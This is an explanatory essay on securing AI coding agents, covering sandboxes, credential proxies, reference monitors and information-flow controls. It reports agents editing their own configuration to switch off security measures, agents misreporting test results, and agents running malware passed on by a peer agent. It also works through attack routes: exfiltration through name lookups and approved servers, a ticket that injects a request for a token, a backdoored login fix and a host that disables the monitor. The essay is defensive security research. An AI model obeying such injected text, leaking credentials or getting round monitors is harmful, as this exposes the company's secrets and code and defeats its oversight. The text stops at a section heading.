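An agent that can't leave its microVM can still send out everything it can read, as Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* argues. The usual defense is a network allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and blocks the rest. For the coding agent, the list might contain the repository, the ticket server and the router.

Vercel's sandbox has three network settings: unrestricted access, no access, and access only to listed domains. Unrestricted access is the default, so a customer who never changes the setting has no network boundary. The setting can be changed while the sandbox is running, and Vercel suggests leaving the network open to install software, then closing it before running untrusted code. But installing software can also run untrusted code. The malicious Nx packages began collecting credentials as soon as they were installed,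 so the sandbox shouldn't contain secrets while the network is open.

A filter has to cover all outbound traffic, not only web requests. Vercel gives several examples of failures: a name-lookup service that stays reachable from a supposedly disconnected sandbox, an empty list that the software treats as allowing everything, and a policy engine and a proxy that interpret the same hostname differently. Docker Sandboxes had a fault like the first. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), its allowlist covered web requests, but it forwarded every name lookup without checking the list. An attacker can send data out by putting it in the name being looked up, as in the attack on Claude Code that used `ping`.

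Even a correct list doesn't control what a permitted server does with the data. In October 2026 the security company AIR reported a flaw of this kind in Vercel Sandbox. Servers sometimes contact other addresses while checking a digital certificate. An agent could exploit this to make an approved server send the attacker's server a request that could carry stolen data, without the sandbox itself connecting to a forbidden address. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, quotes AIR's co-founder as saying that Vercel needed time to find a fix. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so this account comes only from AIR. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

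Six weeks earlier, Vercel had finished a public challenge that offered up to a million dollars for breaking its sandbox. AIR thinks the flaw is longstanding, in which case the challenge did not eliminate it. Paying people to look for flaws is still a good idea, but two weeks without a successful attack would be limited evidence that the filter is sound.

Docker warns, in @IT's summary, that a sandbox that blocks all but a long list of destinations may be more open than it looks. A single entry can be very broad. Permission to reach GitHub, for example, covers millions of repositories, any of which might belong to the attacker.

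### Why the agent shouldn't hold its own keys

An allowlist leaves the repository token inside the sandbox, where a hijacked agent can read it and look for a way to send it out. If it succeeds, the company may have very little time to react. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University placed decoy keys in 300 public container images. In the first round, attackers tried half the Amazon cloud keys within 51 seconds and all of them within 15 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). Keys for AI services followed a different pattern. Bots tested OpenAI keys early, then left them alone for weeks before someone emptied an account in a day. If a leaked key goes unused for a week, that is therefore weak evidence that nobody has it.

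Some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the second round had restricted permissions, and the bots never used these to consume tokens. This is a good argument for narrow permissions, but the attackers in this study were looking for free AI service. A narrow repository token might be enough for someone who wants one company's source code.

Strong isolation alone doesn't protect credentials inside the sandbox. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore runs code for agents in microVMs. Researchers at BeyondTrust found that a crafted package name could make AgentCore's software kit execute commands inside the microVM. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that they then read temporary cloud credentials. The microVM's isolation held, but the damage depended on what those credentials permitted, and the attacker's activity could look normal in Amazon's logs.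 The attack required a vulnerable version of the kit, input that the attacker could influence and a sandbox with credentials attached. An agent that didn't need access to Amazon's cloud could therefore have avoided the exposure by running without credentials.

Agents that do need access can use a credential proxy, a program outside the sandbox that adds a secret to approved requests on their way out. This lets the agent use the secret without holding it. Docker and LangChain both offer one. Loganathan (2026), in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, says that LangChain's version reduces exposure through prompt injection, logs, files and malicious dependencies.

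### Pushing the fix for ticket 214

Suppose the coding agent runs in a microVM with a proxy that works as Docker's *Manage credentials* describes, and the company keeps its repository on GitHub.

1. The company stores the repository token outside the sandbox. Inside, the setting that would normally contain the token holds a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`.
2. The agent finishes its fix and runs `git push`. The request goes to the proxy.
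3. The proxy checks that the network rules allow the destination and that the request matches a service for which the company has supplied a credential.
4. The proxy overwrites the authorization header, the part of the request that proves the sender's identity, with the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.
5. GitHub accepts the push, and its reply returns to the agent.

The agent can push code, open pull requests and read issues much as before, but it can't print the token in a log, commit it to a file or send it to a stranger. The token never enters the model's context, so a malicious router can't copy it from there. If the agent steals the placeholder, it can't use it anywhere else.

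Git can also connect over SSH, which uses a private key instead of a token to prove identity. In that case, Docker's sandbox forwards signature requests to a program on the host. Code in the sandbox can obtain signatures while the connection lasts, but it can't copy the key.

In both cases a hijacked agent can still use the company's authority. The proxy receives a valid request to an approved address and attaches the token, whether the request carries the date fix or a backdoor. If the token covers other private repositories, the agent can read those too. It may also be able to publish the source code, because Docker's list of GitHub addresses includes the one for gists, which are text files that users share. A token with the right permission would let the agent put the code in a public gist. The Nx malware similarly sent out stolen files through its victims' own GitHub accounts.

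With broad enough permissions, the agent could even create a new key and register it with GitHub. The proxy wouldn't control that key, which would keep working after the sandbox was gone. The company should restrict the token to one repository and withhold administrative rights. It can also require a person to review changes before they reach the main branch, and set rules on individual actions to limit the agent's authority further.

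Docker has an experimental feature for secrets that don't fit in a header. The proxy replaces a placeholder with the real secret wherever the placeholder appears in a request to an approved server. If the feature works as described, a hijacked agent might write the placeholder into a public comment on that server, and the proxy would publish the secret there. This risk is a good reason to follow Docker's advice to use the header method whenever it is available.

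### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

CVE-2026-136998 was a flaw in the credential proxy of Docker Sandboxes. Developers can extend Docker Sandboxes with a kit, a package that sets up an agent and specifies which credentials it needs and where to send them. When a developer first runs an outside kit, she approves those destinations, and Docker records her choice.

From version 0.43.0, Docker's sandbox software checked only whether the user had approved a service, such as Anthropic, and no longer whether the destination matched that approval. An updated kit could name a different server, and the proxy would send the real key there without asking the user again. The log recorded an ordinary allowed connection, with no sign that the proxy had added a key. This summary comes from IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese report that relays BleepingComputer.

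Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test Anthropic key. According to the trade magazine PCQuest, it affected 13 services, including GitHub. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. The published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. An attacker could exploit the flaw through a malicious update to the kit, without escaping from the microVM or even hijacking the agent. A company that pinned its kits to exact versions would have had some protection.

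Docker had fixed related weaknesses earlier in the year. In July it introduced experimental SSH connections to sandboxes, which copied real keys from the developer's settings into the sandbox. A release five days later turned this copying off by default. In November, Docker (2026) stopped the proxy from filling in custom secrets that had no destination listed. A credential proxy is evidently easy to get slightly wrong, and because it holds every key, a mistake can expose all of them. But Docker fixed these problems quickly, and without a proxy the keys would have been inside the sandbox anyway.

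### The Frontier Model Forum's advice to deployers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that develop advanced AI, issued a brief on agent security on 3 June 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides responsibility among model developers, deployers, makers of tools and harnesses, outside services and users. It suggests five practices for deployers:

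- run agents in sandboxes;
- give them the least access they need;
- monitor them for unusual behaviour;
- validate inputs and outputs;
- keep audit logs where appropriate.

The brief says that deployers "can draw on" these suggestions, and it sets no tests or minimum standards for judging whether a company has done enough. More usefully, it advises against relying on detecting prompt injections. It recommends fixed limits outside the model's reasoning, which an attacker can't remove by changing what the model reads.

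Giving the agent only the access it needed would have helped in the failures at both Vercel and Docker. An agent can't send a secret through an approved server if it can't read the secret, and a stolen token does less harm if it works for only one repository instead of all of them. Monitoring and logs would have done little in either case, because the sandbox recorded only permitted connections.

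The brief also discusses what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. One proposal is never to give an agent all three. The coding agent has all three, since it works on private code, reads tickets that strangers may have written and pushes to a server elsewhere. Removing any of them completely would make it much less useful, but the company could split the work between two agents. One would read the ticket and fill in a short form, without access to the code. The other would work from the form and never see the ticket. The form would need fixed choices or strict limits, because a free-text field could pass a stranger's instructions to the second agent.

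The brief recommends human confirmation for serious or irreversible actions, but it concedes that people may click through the prompts and have only an illusion of oversight.

### No protection from the host

The brief's main attack vectors are prompt injection, memory poisoning and compromised tools, not a hostile host. The controls it recommends would do little against a hostile host, because the host enforces them. A microVM stops the agent from reading the host's memory, but the hypervisor has the same power over a microVM as over any other rented machine. Vercel runs its firewall outside the microVM so that code inside can't tamper with it. Because the firewall is outside, an agent inside also can't verify that it is doing what the agent's owner asked.

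A credential proxy gives the host more power over the agent's traffic. To add a token to an encrypted request, the proxy has to handle the request in plain text, so it can read and change the traffic much as a model router can. The proxy also moves the secret from the sandbox to the machine outside. On a Linux server without a desktop keyring, as most rented machines are, Docker's software stores secrets in a file protected only by permissions. Docker warns that any process able to read the file can retrieve them. The cloud provider can read the file too, and a keyring wouldn't keep the provider out, since the proxy needs the token in memory to use it.

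The company could run the proxy on its own machine and keep only the agent on the rented one. The cloud provider would then never see the token, but it could still send its own requests through the agent's connection for as long as the proxy accepted them, as a hijacked agent could. To keep the provider out of the agent's memory as well, the company would need to run the sandbox inside a confidential virtual machine.

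## Checking each action outside the model

A credential proxy attaches the repository token to harmful pushes as well as honest ones, so the company also needs code that checks each action before it happens. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* assumes that the model is untrusted. Operating systems are built for users who make mistakes and fall for tricks, and they enforce file permissions regardless. In the paper's analogy, the model is the user, the harness is the kernel, and tools are the system calls the user must go through to act.

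### The reference monitor

A reference monitor is code that decides whether each action may go ahead. It must check every action, be impossible for the agent to alter, and be small enough for people to verify.

These conditions are easy to break. A rule on the tool that fetches web pages does little if the agent can also download them with a shell command. A malicious skill can change the list of folders where the machine looks for programs, so that a trusted tool's name starts a different program. A monitor that checks only the name will then approve the call.

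The paper that draws the operating-system analogy tested 16 attacks on each of four open-source personal agents, mostly in their recommended default settings. Each test started from a clean copy of a virtual machine and monitored the machine's kernel for the attack's effect instead of relying on the agent's own report. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

| Agent | Approach | Attacks that worked | Blocked | Not applicable |
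|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, no sandbox by default | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Security-focused rewrite | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Core loop under 6,000 lines, sandbox switched on | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 | 5 | 0 |

All four agents gave one user's secrets to another, and all four sent messages to strangers on request. OpenClaw and IronClaw also edited their own configuration files to turn off security measures when an attacker asked them to. IronClaw's score is partly due to its missing features, since four of the attacks targeted features it doesn't have.

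These tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.5, successful attacks fell from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw but only from 7 to 6 on IronClaw. They conclude that the choice of model makes a negligible difference to a substantial part of the attacks. That seems too strong for OpenClaw, though they mostly didn't rewrite their prompts for the new model, and a determined attacker would.

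*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) explains that attack success rates are hard to interpret because they don't show whether the model refused or an outer check blocked the action. A company that relies on the model's refusals may lose that protection when it changes models, but a working reference monitor will still be there.

### Fixed rules on tools and arguments

The simplest monitor compares each action with a list of rules, as Omega's policies do. For the coding agent, it could work like this:

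1. The harness parses the model's reply into a tool name and arguments.
2. The monitor looks up the tool. If no rule mentions it, the monitor refuses the call.
3. The monitor compares each argument with the rule. A file must be in the project folder, for example, and a push must go to one branch.
4. It checks any running totals, such as the number of pushes so far.
5. It passes the call to the tool or returns an error to the model.

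The running totals matter because an agent can split a forbidden action into permitted pieces. If a payment agent may send at most $1,000 a day, a rule that checks each payment separately will allow three payments of $400 in one day.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) presents ePCA, a system that uses a logic solver for such cases. It turns each proposed action into logical constraints and checks them against fixed safety rules. In the payment example, the constraints would be that $800 has already gone out, that this payment adds $400, and that the total can't exceed $1,000. These can't all be true, so ePCA blocks the payment.

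In their test with multi-step financial transfers, no attack succeeded and the solver blocked no legitimate transfer. The core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average. In a second test, an agent failed to get data out of a simulated company in 12 rounds. These are good results, but they cover two scenarios that the researchers designed. A solver can prove that an action obeys the written rules, but it can't detect a missing rule. The proof also depends on an accurate translation of the action into logic.

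Many actions are hard to classify in advance. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool call a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the tool, its arguments and the files involved. Deleting a database scores 0.95. The system runs low-scoring calls, blocks high-scoring ones and has a second model judge the rest. It also filters incoming text, issues permissions that expire, and restores an earlier state after it detects an attack. Restoring an earlier state can repair a damaged file, but it can't recall a token that the agent has already sent. Across five attack scenarios, the system reduced attack success by about 42 per cent and unsafe behaviour by about 38 per cent on average, compared with unprotected agents.

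The main weakness of fixed rules is that the same action can be right in one task and wrong in another. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) reports an example from its tests of Progent, a system in which developers write rules for each tool. In some tasks, the user asks the agent to email a colleague named Lily. In others, the user asks for something else, and an injected instruction tells the agent to email her the attacker's text. A fixed rule about Lily's address must either let the attack through or block the legitimate emails.

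In Sequeira and Iqbal's own benchmark, Progent blocked 97.7 per cent of attacks but allowed only 69.2 per cent of legitimate runs. They were testing a competitor to their own system, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the problem with Lily's address would arise with any list of permitted recipients.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control labels data and restricts where it may go based on those labels. Confidentiality labels record who may read the data, and integrity labels record whether it came from a trusted source. According to *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep data between requests, the confidentiality rule stops sensitive data from reaching unauthorised destinations, and the integrity rule stops untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need reliable inputs.

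When an agent combines data, the labels combine too. Suppose the company, the ticket vendor and the stranger may all read ticket 214, while only the company may read the repository token. If both are in the context, only readers on both lists may receive what the model writes next:

{company, vendor, stranger} ∩ {company} = {company}

A single untrusted item in the context makes the whole context untrusted for integrity purposes. Nobody can reliably trace which words caused the model's next action, so the harness has to treat every part of the context as a possible influence on it.

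This simple method is safe but severe. Once the agent has read ticket 214, its context is untrusted, and a rule against consequential actions in an untrusted context would stop it from pushing any fix at all. FIDES, a system from Microsoft that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, reduces the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans:

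1. A tool returns a result, and FIDES labels it.
2. If the result would change the label of the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. FIDES fills in the contents when it makes the call.
4. If the planning model needs to know something in the variable, it asks a quarantined model. That model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as a number or one of several choices.
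5. Before each consequential call, a policy engine checks the labels of the context and the arguments.

This format, like a fixed-choice form passed between two agents, leaves no room for a stranger's instructions. The stranger's text might still change an answer from "no" to "yes".

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants injected instructions in data an agent reads while doing office, banking and travel tasks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in the benchmark. It also completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. With the policies turned off, FIDES completed 6.3 per cent fewer tasks than the basic agent, so hiding data can itself keep an agent from finishing tasks. Practical injections also succeeded without the policies, so they are still needed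 even though hiding text helps the agent do useful work within them.

The guarantee covers data that the agent copies into its actions, but it doesn't fully cover what an observer might infer from which actions the agent chose. It also depends on tool descriptions being trustworthy, so it doesn't cover tool poisoning.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A separate, quarantined model extracts information from untrusted documents, so injected text can change a value in the program but can't add a step. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy function that checks these records before every call.

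Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks. They also describe ways information could leak without breaking a rule. For example, if a program makes one web request for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the requests learns the number, even though no request contains it.

CaMeL is poorly suited to a request like "Fix the date bug in ticket 214" because nobody can plan the fix before reading the ticket. Sequeira and Iqbal cite a result in which CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks in AgentDyn, a newer benchmark. FIDES can let the planning model make more queries as it works, but a bug description often needs free text, and reading that text makes the context untrusted again.

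More recent systems try to recover some of this lost work. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a subordinate agent read untrusted data and still use tools, but lowers its privileges to those of the data's source. When *APPA* (2026) blocks an action, it searches for another route that the policy permits. The agent in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) asks a person for approval only when an action fails a label check. Label tracking reduced its need for human help without reducing the number of tasks it completed. People may also read approval requests more carefully when there are fewer of them.

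### Provenance checks on sequences of actions

A provenance check looks at how an agent arrived at an action, including what it did beforehand and where each argument came from. Agent-Sentry learns these patterns from earlier runs. Before each action with an outside effect, such as sending an email, it makes up to three checks:

1. A classifier compares the sequence of calls and the sources of the arguments with past legitimate runs and past attacks. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
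2. For ambiguous actions, a second check looks up sensitive arguments such as recipients and account numbers. It allows the action if past legitimate runs used the same values and their sources are trustworthy.
3. A language model judges whatever is left by comparing the action with the user's request.

The middle step would handle Lily's address correctly. Her address is on the list, but in the attack it comes from untrusted text, so the judge checks the action and finds no request to email anyone.

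Sequeira and Iqbal tested this on 5,380 recorded runs from seven agents, 2,081 of which contained successful attacks. They also tested it on 126 legitimate runs and 544 attacks from the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks.

| System | Test | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, learned classifier | Own benchmark, new runs | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Agent-Sentry, learned classifier | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, new runs | 91.2% | 69.1% |
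| Agent-Sentry, simple rules | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, new runs | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, simple rules | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, runs used to build it | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Progent | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 99.3% | 31.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the figures in the fourth row, which come from testing Agent-Sentry on the same runs the researchers used to build it. They argue that this comparison is fair because the written policies for Progent and CaMeL also cover the whole benchmark. But those figures aren't a good guide to how Agent-Sentry would handle new requests. The third row is a better guide, and in that row Agent-Sentry blocks more attacks than Progent but also interrupts more legitimate work.

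CaMeL blocked nearly everything, including most of the legitimate work, and took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4.3 for Agent-Sentry with the learned classifier. It completed 31 per cent of the legitimate work, much less than the 67 per cent that Tallam and Miller report, but this test includes AgentDyn's harder tasks and a competitor ran it.

Agent-Sentry also relies on the model that drives the agent to report the source of each argument, and an injection could make these reports false. Agent-Sentry compares some of them with the original text, but Sequeira and Iqbal accept that this only reduces the problem. Their tests replayed recorded attacks on undefended agents, so no attacker could adapt.

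*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separately checks who authorised an action and where its data came from, without relying on the model's reports. To check authorisation, it keeps a ledger of approvals. When a user approves an action, AGATE stores a hash of the tool and its exact arguments, along with an expiry time and a number of permitted uses (30 minutes and three uses by default). If the agent then changes an argument, such as the recipient, the hash no longer matches and the agent needs a new approval. Text in a document never counts as an approval, even if it claims that the user has already agreed.

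To track data, AGATE records 12-character pieces of what the agent reads and looks for them in later actions that cross a protected boundary. This can catch secrets that don't look like secrets. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance guide tells the agent to put a "deployment check" value, which is actually the server's password, into a public internet record. A filter that searches for the word "password" would miss it, but AGATE can match the value to the file it came from.

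Zhang and colleagues examined 12 scenarios involving business tools for tasks such as refunds and messages, in two harnesses, but don't report an overall attack success rate. In OpenCode, where AGATE could only record its findings, in all 12 scenarios the agent made the call the researchers were watching for. In DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block calls, this happened in two scenarios, and one of those calls was legitimate. In the other, AGATE blocked an attempt to permanently delete a mailbox, but the agent rewrote the arguments and the second attempt went through. The two harnesses also differ in other ways, so the gap between 12 and two doesn't measure AGATE's effect.

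AGATE also blocked at least one action in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five of the eight blocked actions were legitimate reuse of a file's contents, which is hard to distinguish from theft by searching for copied text. The researchers didn't measure how many of the tasks failed as a result.

### Stopping the token theft

Suppose the company has left the repository token in a settings file that the coding agent can read. In ticket 214, a stranger files a bug report that includes a request for the token "for verification". If the model obeys, the agent reads the ticket, opens the settings file and calls its web-request tool with the token and the stranger's address.

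Fixed rules can stop this attack at the settings file, if the company has listed that file as forbidden. Otherwise they stop the web request, because the stranger's address isn't on the approved list. But the stranger could ask the agent to post the token as a comment on ticket 214 instead. The ticket server is an approved address, so a rule that checks only addresses would let the comment through.

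Information-flow control blocks both versions of the attack because only the company may read the token, and outsiders could read it on the stranger's server or the public ticket. The integrity rule also blocks the call because the context contains an untrusted ticket. FIDES might stop the attack even earlier by keeping the ticket's text in a variable, so the planning model never reads the stranger's request.

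Agent-Sentry would detect that the stranger's address came from the ticket and not from the developer. Its classifier may block the call on that basis. If it doesn't, the list of known values won't help, because it leaves out web addresses, which change too often. The judge would then compare the call with the instruction to fix a date bug and should block it.

AGATE would find no approval for the request, unless the company had allowed the web-request tool for general use. It would also recognise the token from the settings file and block the transfer to an outside address. An agent that encoded the token first might get past this second check. Zhang and colleagues designed AGATE to decode common formats before matching, but their tests didn't include that feature.

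### A harmful fix that looks ordinary

Now suppose the stranger's bug report describes a real crash instead of asking for the token. The product's login code crashes when it reads a session's expiry date in an unusual format, and the report suggests treating any unreadable date as still valid. The agent makes the change, the crash stops and the tests pass, but anyone who can supply a garbled expiry date can now stay logged in forever.

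Fixed rules allow a malicious change to the login code, because the agent is permitted to edit that code and push to its own branch. Each tool-call argument is what the company would expect in a legitimate fix.

No secret leaves the company either, so the confidentiality labels don't matter. A strict integrity rule would block the edit, since the edit depends on a stranger's text, but it would also block every fix based on an outsider's bug report. The company would probably have to relax the rule. The integrity labels could still be useful if the harness marked the change as influenced by untrusted text and required a person to review it before it reached the main branch.

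The provenance checks have even less evidence of an attack. Reading a ticket, editing a file, running the tests and pushing the result is the normal sequence for a bug fix, and the developer asked the agent to work from the ticket. Sequeira and Iqbal concede that their judge won't reliably catch a convincing fake invoice with the attacker's account number on it, and the stranger's bug report is the same kind of deception. AGATE treats edits inside the project as internal work and applies only its resource limits to them.

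To catch the flaw, someone has to work out what the new code does. A careful reviewer might ask why the code treats an unreadable date as valid, and a security test could try such a date. Ordinary tests are a poor substitute, as Luo and colleagues showed with patches altered by a router.

### What each design has to trust

The papers describe their attackers in detail but give much less detail about the host machine. The last column of this table therefore lists what each design needs from the host to work.

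| Design | Model | Harness | Tools | User | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ePCA | Treated as the attacker | Monitor and solver trusted | Results may be hostile | Messages may be hostile | Must protect the monitor's memory |
| SafeHarness | Weights intact, decisions checked | Trusted | Descriptions and results may be hostile | Messages may be hostile | Must keep the harness code unchanged |
| FIDES | Trusted, but untrusted data can mislead it | Trusted | Descriptions trusted, results labelled | Trusted | Must run the policy engine correctly |
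| CaMeL | Privileged model trusted to write the plan | Program runner and policies trusted | Results may be hostile | Trusted | Must run the program and policies correctly |
| Agent-Sentry | Trusted at the start, but an injection may hijack it | Trusted | Code trusted, outside content may be hostile | Trusted | Must deliver content unaltered |
| AGATE | Untrusted | Interception of calls and approval events trusted | Descriptions and results may be hostile | Limited by the operator's rules | Must protect the policy and approval records |

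The user column matters most when an agent serves people outside the company that runs it. A customer-service agent shouldn't treat every customer as trusted, so FIDES, CaMeL and Agent-Sentry would need more rules for that use. AGATE handles this case by letting the operator decide which tools a user can approve. When the operator and the user are the same person, as with a personal assistant, that person both sets the limits on approval and gives the approval.

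A malicious router complicates the model column. Any call the router alters is still checked by a monitor on the company's machine and subject to fixed rules. But the router could rewrite CaMeL's plan before any untrusted document arrives, and CaMeL would treat the altered plan as trusted. With Agent-Sentry, the router could forge the reports of where each argument came from, and perhaps the judge's verdicts.

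### Switching off the monitor

Each of these designs assumes that the host runs the monitor honestly. Wu and colleagues state that their attacker can't bypass the monitor or change its rules, but a cloud provider that controls the hypervisor can do both.

By Yee's argument, the host can skip the monitor's check. It can also interfere less conspicuously by changing the repository token's label from secret to public or adding the stranger's address to the approved list. With AGATE, it could restore an old copy of the approval ledger, so an approval with no uses left becomes valid again. The log might then show a properly approved action.

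The company could run the monitor inside a confidential virtual machine, as Omega does with its orchestrator, or keep the monitor and the repository token on its own machine, so that the rented machine has to request each push. Fixed rules work reasonably well on the company's machine, since the monitor can read the branch and the changed files from the request. Information-flow and provenance checks are harder to move because they depend on a record of what the agent has read, and the host supplies that record if the harness stays on the rented machine.

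## Hostile agents among cooperating agents

A monitor on the company's own machine can check everything the coding agent does, but not what the testing firm's agent does. That agent runs on another firm's host, with a harness and model that the company never sees. The company receives only the messages that the testing firm's agent sends, and the coding agent acts on them.

Suppose the testing agent has turned hostile, by any of the routes already described. It can misreport results and declare that a faulty patch passed, or stop working and leave the coding agent waiting. It can pass on an instruction it picked up elsewhere. It can also persuade the coding agent, which has the repository token and an account on the company's machine, to do something the testing agent can't do itself.

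### One message from the testing agent

An attack of the last kind might go like this:

1. The testing agent installs the packages it needs to run the tests. One of them contains a line of text addressed to AI agents, and the testing agent obeys it.
2. It reports to the coding agent that 338 of 340 tests passed. The other two, it says, need the project's settings, so the coding agent should run a short command and send back the output.
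3. The coding agent's harness adds this report to the context. The coding agent asked for a report, so nothing about its arrival is odd.
4. The coding agent runs the command under the company's account. The output includes the repository token, and the coding agent sends it as requested.
5. The testing agent forwards the token to the attacker.

Nobody broke into the company's machine, and each message came from the expected sender over an encrypted connection. A credential proxy would have kept the token from the coding agent, and information-flow control would have kept the token from reaching another firm. Neither measure would help if the testing agent lied about the 338 tests.

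A review published in September 2026 examines such attacks across 197 earlier works. Its short title, *SoK* (for "systematisation of knowledge"), is the same as that of a different paper, the survey of tool attacks cited earlier. The review describes each attack by where the attacker starts, which interactions the attack passes through and what finally fails. In its main example, hostile content enters from outside, and trusted agents relay it to an agent that can run code or send email. Each handoff can look valid on its own, so the violation becomes clear only when someone traces where the instruction came from and what authority it gained on the way.

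Agents can also mislead a group without stating a falsehood. *SoK* cites work in which individually truthful reports led a group to a false conclusion. A hostile testing agent could do this by reporting only the tests that passed.

### How an attack spreads

An instruction that reaches one agent can spread to others if that agent repeats it in its own messages. *SoK* cites several demonstrations of malicious prompts that spread this way, and one of a contagious attack that blocks agents from working. The connections between agents determine how far an attack can reach, and shared memory determines how long it lasts. An instruction can also spread when an agent creates other agents, since the new ones may inherit both the instruction and the authority to act on it.

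Researchers have studied how attacks spread much more than how to recover from them. To clean up after the attack above, the company would have to find every agent that received the testing agent's text, every memory that now contains it and every permission granted because of it. Some of those may belong to other firms.

*SoK* also cautions that some attacks on groups of agents, such as a prompt injection, may work just as well on one agent alone. To tell whether an attack depends on the group, researchers have to remove the interaction between agents and see whether the attack still succeeds. One study it praises split a harmful prompt into pieces and tested them both separately and together, which showed that the harm came from the combination.

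### Refusing a user, obeying a peer

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti et al., 2025) tested whether models are as cautious with other agents as with people. The study gave 18 models a command to decode and run malware that would give an attacker remote control of the machine. In the first set-up, a user sent the command directly. In the second, the command was hidden as tiny white text in a document that the agent retrieved. In the third, an agent without terminal access read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent that had access.

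| Source of the command | Models that ran the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| A poisoned document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

In the document and peer tests, the user still got a correct answer to their question, so they had no reason to suspect anything.

The 100 per cent figure means that every model obeyed a peer at least once, not that any model always did. The researchers used six versions of the prompt, with up to three runs of each, and counted a model as vulnerable if a single run succeeded. The evidence that models trust peers more than people is narrower than the paper's summary suggests. Only one model, a version of Llama 4, refused the user but ran the malware for a peer. Two others, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, obeyed both the user and a peer but refused the poisoned document.

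Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models relax their safety rules for other AI systems. That may be right, but the second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, so it may have been following its role. A cleaner test would have had a person send the same bare command to the same agent. The models also date from July 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The reason for the behavior matters less to a company running such an agent, because an agent that runs whatever other agents send it is only as safe as the one most easily fooled.

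### Thirteen attacks on a chain of agents

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, November 2026) gives more recent figures for systems in which each agent does the part of a task it can handle, then chooses another agent for the rest. No agent sees or controls the whole plan.

In the experiments, teams of four agents worked on puzzles whose clues were divided among the agents, so that none could solve a puzzle alone. One agent, picked at random, was hostile. Each attack was run 100 times on each of two models. The table shows nine of the 13 attacks.

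| What the hostile agent does | Measure | GPT-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a wrong answer to the user | Tasks ruined | 100% | 100% |
| Rewrites the user's task | Tasks ruined | 100% | 100% |
| Tells an honest agent to give a wrong answer | Tasks ruined | 86% | 91% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | Tasks ruined | 46% | 86% |
| Alters the record of earlier work | Tasks ruined | 43% | 56% |
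| Pads the task with extra text | Input tokens | 7.7 times normal | 1.5 times normal |
| Appoints itself coordinator | Running time | 2.7 times normal | 3.2 times normal |
| Asks an agent for its stored memories | Text leaked | 94% | 55% |
| Asks an agent for its system prompt | Text leaked | 1% | 33% |

The percentages of ruined tasks count only runs that the team would otherwise have got right and that reached the hostile agent. With GPT-6.1-sol, about 70 per cent of the otherwise correct runs reached it, so a false intermediate result spoiled roughly a third of all the tasks the team could solve. Of the attacks, this one is most like a testing agent that misreports its results. It is harder to notice than a wrong final answer because an honest agent writes the conclusion.

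The leaked memories were records of earlier tasks, which in a commercial setting could include other customers' work. The 94 per cent figure refers only to memories that the target had retrieved as relevant to the current task, not to everything it had stored. GPT-6.1-sol almost never disclosed its system prompt but readily shared its memories, perhaps because its training covered requests for the system prompt but not requests for memories.

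The attacks that raised costs left most answers correct. With GPT-6.1-sol, accuracy fell from 91 per cent to between 74 and 84 per cent, so a customer might notice only slow service and a large bill.

### Why seven agents tolerate two hostile members

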